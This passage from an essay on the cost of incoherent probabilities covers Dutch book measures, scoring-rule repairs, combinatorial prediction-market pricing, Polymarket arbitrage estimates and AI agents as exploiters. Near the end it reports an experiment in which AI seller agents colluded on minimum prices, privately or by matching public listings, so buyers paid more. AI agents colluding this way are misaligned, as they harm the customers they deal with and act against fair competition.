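The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 70% and no rain 50%. Another answers ten unrelated yes/no questions, each time giving 56% to yes and 50% to no. A third gives every horse in a race of 100 a 1.2% chance of winning. In each case a bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on every outcome:

| Limit on the bets | Rain | Ten questions | Horse race |
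|---|---|---|---|
| Total stake of one unit | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| One unit on each bet | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Loss as a share of what the forecaster pays | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The rain forecaster is the least coherent by the measure in the top row, and the forecaster with ten questions is the least coherent by the measure in the middle row. By the measure in the bottom row, the race forecaster is as incoherent as the rain forecaster.

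The losses in the first two rows also measure how far the probabilities are from coherence, as De Bona and Finger (2015) showed in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. The guaranteed loss, as before, equals the largest correction that any single probability needs. With a limit on each bet, the loss equals the sum of all the corrections. In the race, every horse's chance has to fall by 0.002, so the hundred corrections add up to 0.20.

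The realistic limit on stakes depends on who is betting. One opponent with a fixed budget will put all of it on the worst contradiction, so only the largest correction matters. A company whose agent deals with thousands of customers, each able to stake only a little, may lose on every contradiction at once. If an agent picks up ten more unrelated contradictions of the same size as it learns, its guaranteed loss stays the same, but the sum of the corrections increases. The guaranteed loss may therefore understate how much an agent with many customers stands to lose as its knowledge grows.

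### A repair that helps whatever happens

Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate than they need to be, even if nobody bets. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the Brier score before averaging, which is the sum of the squared differences between each claim's stated probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible world. Coherent forecasts have no such alternative.

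For the Brier score, the proof is a short piece of geometry. Let *f* be the list of stated probabilities, *g* the nearest coherent list, and *v* any possible world, written as 1s and 0s. The coherent lists fill a solid region without dents, so the straight line from *g* to *v* lies inside it. If the angle at *g* between the directions to *f* and *v* were less than 90 degrees, a small step from *g* towards *v* would bring it closer to *f*, and *g* would not be the nearest point after all. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives

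|*f* − *v*|² ≥ |*f* − *g*|² + |*g* − *v*|².

The left side is the penalty for the original forecast, and the last term is the penalty for the repaired one. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast therefore reduces the penalty by at least the square of the distance moved, whichever world turns out to be real.

Predd and colleagues use a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must happen whenever the first does. Let the events be that a delivery is more than a day late and that it is late at all. The nearest coherent forecast gives both 0.75:

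| Forecast (more than a day late, late) | More than a day late | Up to a day late | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated: 0.95, 0.55 | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| Halfway: 0.85, 0.65 | 0.145 | 0.845 | 1.145 |
| Nearest coherent: 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

Each probability moved by 0.20, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is exactly what the forecaster gets in two of the three worlds. Moving each probability only halfway guarantees at least 0.06. In general, moving a fraction *t* of the way guarantees 2*t* − *t*² of the full repair's guaranteed improvement, so the first half of a repair adds three times as much guaranteed improvement as the second.

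Because of the square, removing a contradiction that is a tenth as large improves accuracy by only about a hundredth as much, but a bettor can still make a tenth of the profit from it. An agent that faces no bettors therefore has very little reason to look for small contradictions, which fits the earlier finding that losses from bad decisions tracked the models' accuracy and not their incoherence. If someone is betting against the agent, much smaller contradictions still matter.

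The theorem applies to any proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Under squared error, someone who believes a claim is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. If the penalty were the plain difference, they would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so the rule would reward misstating their belief. Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each claim, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to much weaker conditions.

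An agent can also benefit without aiming for full coherence. Dragonevskiy notes that the same proof works if the agent removes only the contradictions within small groups of claims. Such an agent moves to the nearest point of a larger region that still contains every possible world, so its score improves in all of them.

### Repairs that can hurt

Making a forecast coherent can make it less accurate, depending on how the forecaster repairs it. Suppose the forecaster fixes the delivery forecast by raising the lower probability, so that both are 0.95. No bettor can now be sure of a profit, but if the delivery arrives on time, the penalty is 1.805 instead of the original 1.205.

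Staffel's defense of approximate coherence takes this into account. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (Konek 2022) reports her result that any incoherent set of probabilities can be nudged towards coherence in a way that is certain to make it more accurate and to shrink the possible Dutch book. Konek accepts this but doubts that the size of a Dutch book measures how well probabilities guide action. Somebody can be hard to exploit and still choose badly, like the forecaster who says 0.95 twice. Konek would measure practical value, like accuracy, with proper scoring rules, and shows that some nudge still improves both if the two rules are similar enough. Konek's measure seems better suited to an agent that mostly makes decisions and seldom takes bets.

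An incoherent agent also has to go on learning, and a bad update can make matters worse. De Bona and Staffel give an example with two people, Jane and Clara, which works with deliveries too. Both give 0.4 to "late, with rain", 0.4 to "late, without rain" and 0.9 to "late". The two parts add up to only 0.8, so with at most one unit on each bet, a bettor can win 0.10 from either of them. If the delivery turns out to be late, Jane plans to give rain 0.5 and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Each will be perfectly coherent afterwards. But a bettor who knows Clara's plan can do the following:

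1. Before the news, sell her a ticket on "late, with rain" for 0.40, buy one on "late, without rain" for 0.40, and sell her four tenths of a ticket on "late" for 0.36.
2. If the delivery is on time, every ticket is worthless, and the bettor keeps 0.36.
3. If it is late, pay her 0.40 on the "late" ticket, buy back the rain ticket for 0.30 and sell her the other one for 0.70. The payment and the two trades cancel, so the bettor again keeps 0.36.

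The bettor still can't be sure of winning more than 0.10 from Jane. De Bona and Staffel propose that an incoherent agent should plan its updates to add as little as possible to its sure loss, as Jane does. For a coherent agent, this is ordinary conditionalization. They observe that people update incoherent beliefs all the time without their incoherence growing out of control.

If that is right, an agent can tolerate old contradictions without passing them on to everything it learns later. But De Bona and Staffel describe good updates, not how to compute them, and in a large network of beliefs the computation could be as hard as inference. Boris Babic, who studied incoherent agents that update by a cruder rule, reached the opposite conclusion and argues against the advice to approximate an ideal reasoner.

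### Bets on the same race

An exchange that takes bets on linked events needs compute to keep its prices coherent and can lose money if they aren't. In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, so a ticket's price works as a probability. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) starts with the example of a racetrack, where a bet on a horse to win has no direct effect on the odds that it finishes in the top two. Logically it should, but the track handles the two kinds of bet separately.

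They asked how hard it would be to price such bets together. Their exchange uses an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets its prices based on the tickets it has sold. To keep the prices consistent, the program must add up one product for every possible finishing order. For bets of the form "this horse finishes third", the sum is a permanent, the same quantity the agent with two photographs needed to match the cars. If the rows of that table stood for three horses and the columns for three places, with larger numbers where the program had sold more tickets, the consistent price of a bet on horse 1 to win would again be 40/49, or $0.82.

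Chen and colleagues prove that computing these prices is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Pricing bets that one horse will beat another is also #P-hard. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of market makers. But an exchange that only pairs up willing bettors, without quoting its own prices, can match bets on finishing places in polynomial time.

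Robin Hanson, who invented the pricing rule, suggested running separate market makers on overlapping groups of events and letting traders profit from the differences between them until the prices agree. Traders then do the checking instead of the exchange, and their profits pay them for it.

In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) had the exchange remove arbitrage itself instead of leaving it to traders. They wanted to attract traders who bring information, not ones who only calculate faster than the exchange, and they suspected that typical cases were easier to compute than the worst ones. They tested their approach on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, in which 64 teams play 63 games, giving 2⁶³ possible outcomes, or about nine billion billion.

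Their program describes these outcomes by short rules instead of listing them. One such rule is that two teams due to meet in the fifth round can't both win five games. After a batch of trades, the program looks for the nearest coherent prices by calling an integer-programming solver, a tool for optimizing over whole-number choices. The distance to those prices, measured in a way that matches the pricing formula, equals the profit a trader could have guaranteed.

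Kroer and colleagues replayed about 88,000 trades on 5,000 kinds of ticket for a tournament. The full calculation was sometimes too slow to use, but once it became fast enough, its prices predicted the games better than those of a quicker method that removes only some contradictions. Its first step, working out which tickets the finished games had already settled, was fast even when the full calculation was too slow, and that step alone improved the forecasts. This is good evidence that typical instances can be much easier than one would expect from the theorem, although a tournament has an unusually tidy structure.

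### What arbitrageurs collect

Most exchanges leave it to traders to correct incoherent prices, so their records show how much money tolerating incoherence costs. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) examined 86 million bids placed on Polymarket, a large prediction market, from April 2024 to April 2025. They looked for accounts that had bought sets of tickets for less than their guaranteed payout or sold them for more.

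Finding linked markets was the difficult part. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic with the same closing date, and had a language model list which combinations of answers were possible. Of 46,360 pairs of markets tied to the November 2024 US election, the model marked 1,576 as linked. A program narrowed these to 374 that seemed to allow a sure profit, and a manual check left 13.

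| Where the prices conflicted | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question | $10.6 million |
| A list of outcomes of which exactly one happens | $29.0 million |
| Separate markets with linked questions | $95,000 |

The total was $39.6 million, of which one account made $2.0 million in about 4,000 transactions. Nearly all the money came from the simplest contradictions. The linked markets may have brought in so little because few such pairs existed, little money was available in them, or traders also found the links hard to spot.

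These totals are probably much too high as a measure of sure losses. Saguillo and colleagues treated trades up to about an hour apart as parts of one arbitrage, even when traders left out unlikely outcomes. A trader who buys "yes" and then buys "no" forty minutes later has carried a risk in between. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only complete sets that a trader bought within ten minutes, or exchanged for cash and other tickets within seconds of buying them. They also left out bets on "yes" against "no", because Polymarket keeps a single list of offers for both. (An offer to buy "yes" at $0.40 is automatically an offer to sell "no" at $0.60.) They found $291,424 for the same year, about a hundredth of the earlier figure for lists of outcomes, and $1.12 million for their whole sample.

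For comparison, traders on Polymarket exchanged over $3.7 billion during the 2024 elections. The strict estimate is less than 0.01% of that, and the generous one is about 1%.

Contradictory prices last longest where exploiting them ties up money. Suppose exactly one of *A*, *B* and *C* will happen. A ticket against *A* and a ticket against *B* together pay $1 if *A* or *B* happens and $2 if *C* happens, the same as $1 in cash plus a ticket on *C*. Polymarket lets traders make that exchange immediately, but not the reverse. In order books from the spring of 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable contradictions that traders could exploit by converting tickets, and 2,098 in the other direction, where traders had to wait for the result to collect. The typical profit on a conversion also fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to $0.08 by early 2026, which suggests growing competition among traders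 who exploit these contradictions.

Contradictions are still more common between linked markets than within single markets. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the offers on 173 basketball games. Within single markets, they found seven chances of a sure profit during play, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds. Between the market on who would win and the market on who would win by a given margin, they found 290, lasting about 16 seconds during play, even though they checked the linked markets at far fewer moments. The median return was about 1%, and in three quarters of the linked cases a trader could buy only about 15 tickets on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

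So small offers limit losses in a market even when its prices conflict. Those losses fall on the traders who left badly priced offers open, so the exchange has little reason to pay for better prices. An AI agent that quoted its own probabilities would bear both the losses and the cost of keeping them coherent.

### Whether the exploiters keep up

The bar with 100 regulars, at most one of whom is ever missing, shows how the loss depends on both sides. Suppose an agent checks its claims in groups of *a* and raises each regular's probability to 1 − 1/*a*, the lowest figure at which groups of that size are consistent. A bettor who can combine *b* claims then wins 1/*a* − 1/*b* per unit staked if *b* is larger than *a*, and nothing otherwise:

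| | Bettor combines 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks groups of 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Agent checks groups of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agent checks groups of 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

An agent that can check wider groups than the bettor loses nothing, although its beliefs are still incoherent. If the bettor can check groups twice as wide as the agent can, the agent's loss shrinks as both widths grow, from 0.05 at 10 against 20 to 0.01 at 50 against 100. This result depends on the example, in which wider groups reveal less and less. But an agent that gives an unsolvable formula a 40% chance of having a solution loses 0.4 per unit staked, however much else it has checked.

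The cost of tolerating incoherence also depends on whether the agent or its rivals can find contradictions more cheaply. Suppose a contradiction would earn bettors $1,000 in all. If finding it takes either side $2,000 of compute, neither should look for it, and tolerating it is cheap because nobody can profit from it. But if the agent would need $2,000 and a rival only $300, the agent should still leave the contradiction alone, and the rival should exploit it. The agent therefore loses money on contradictions that are worth less than it would have to spend to find them but more than a rival would.

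The rival needs only one exploitable contradiction, and it can search for one in private if it can get a copy of the agent. Copies also behave alike, so a bet that works against one will probably work against the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents built on one model independently chose exactly the same name for a branch of their code. But a company can also send a repair to every copy, and an agent can limit stakes, refuse bets or change a price after its first loss.

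Newer models seem to be getting better at noticing other people's contradictions, which is the bettor's main skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually conflict with an honest report. Newer models recovered more of the possible gain from working out whom to ignore. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. The same skill would help an agent defend itself if it also looked for contradictions in its own answers.

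Agents that could hurt each other don't always do so. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The sellers didn't undercut each other and buyers paid more, so an agent's most dangerous opponents may be competitors that cooperate with each other against it. These experiments are indirect evidence at best, because nobody in them tried to build a Dutch book.

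An AI developer and the people trying to exploit its model's incoherence can rent the same chips, so growth in the supply of compute doesn't automatically put either ahead. The profits on Polymarket are far too small to pay for a frontier developer's compute, and a developer that checks its own model will usually be ahead of the people betting against it. But a shop that uses a cheap model to bargain with customers could easily be behind if some of them use a frontier model. As compute grows, the strongest systems may therefore lose less by tolerating incoherence, while the weaker systems that deal with them lose more.

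An experimental market could test this. AI agents would quote prices to one another on many linked events, with real money at stake. Each would divide a fixed compute budget between checking its own prices and looking for mistakes in the others'. Researchers would vary the bettors' budgets from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the sellers', and record what the bettors won after paying for their compute. They would then repeat the market with stronger models at the same budget ratios. If net winnings fall as both sides get stronger, leftover incoherence is getting cheaper for everybody. If winnings stay the same at each ratio, only agents with a compute lead can safely tolerate it. Researchers could also check this outside the laboratory by repeating Gebele and colleagues' strict count on Polymarket's public trading records each year as more traders become AI agents.
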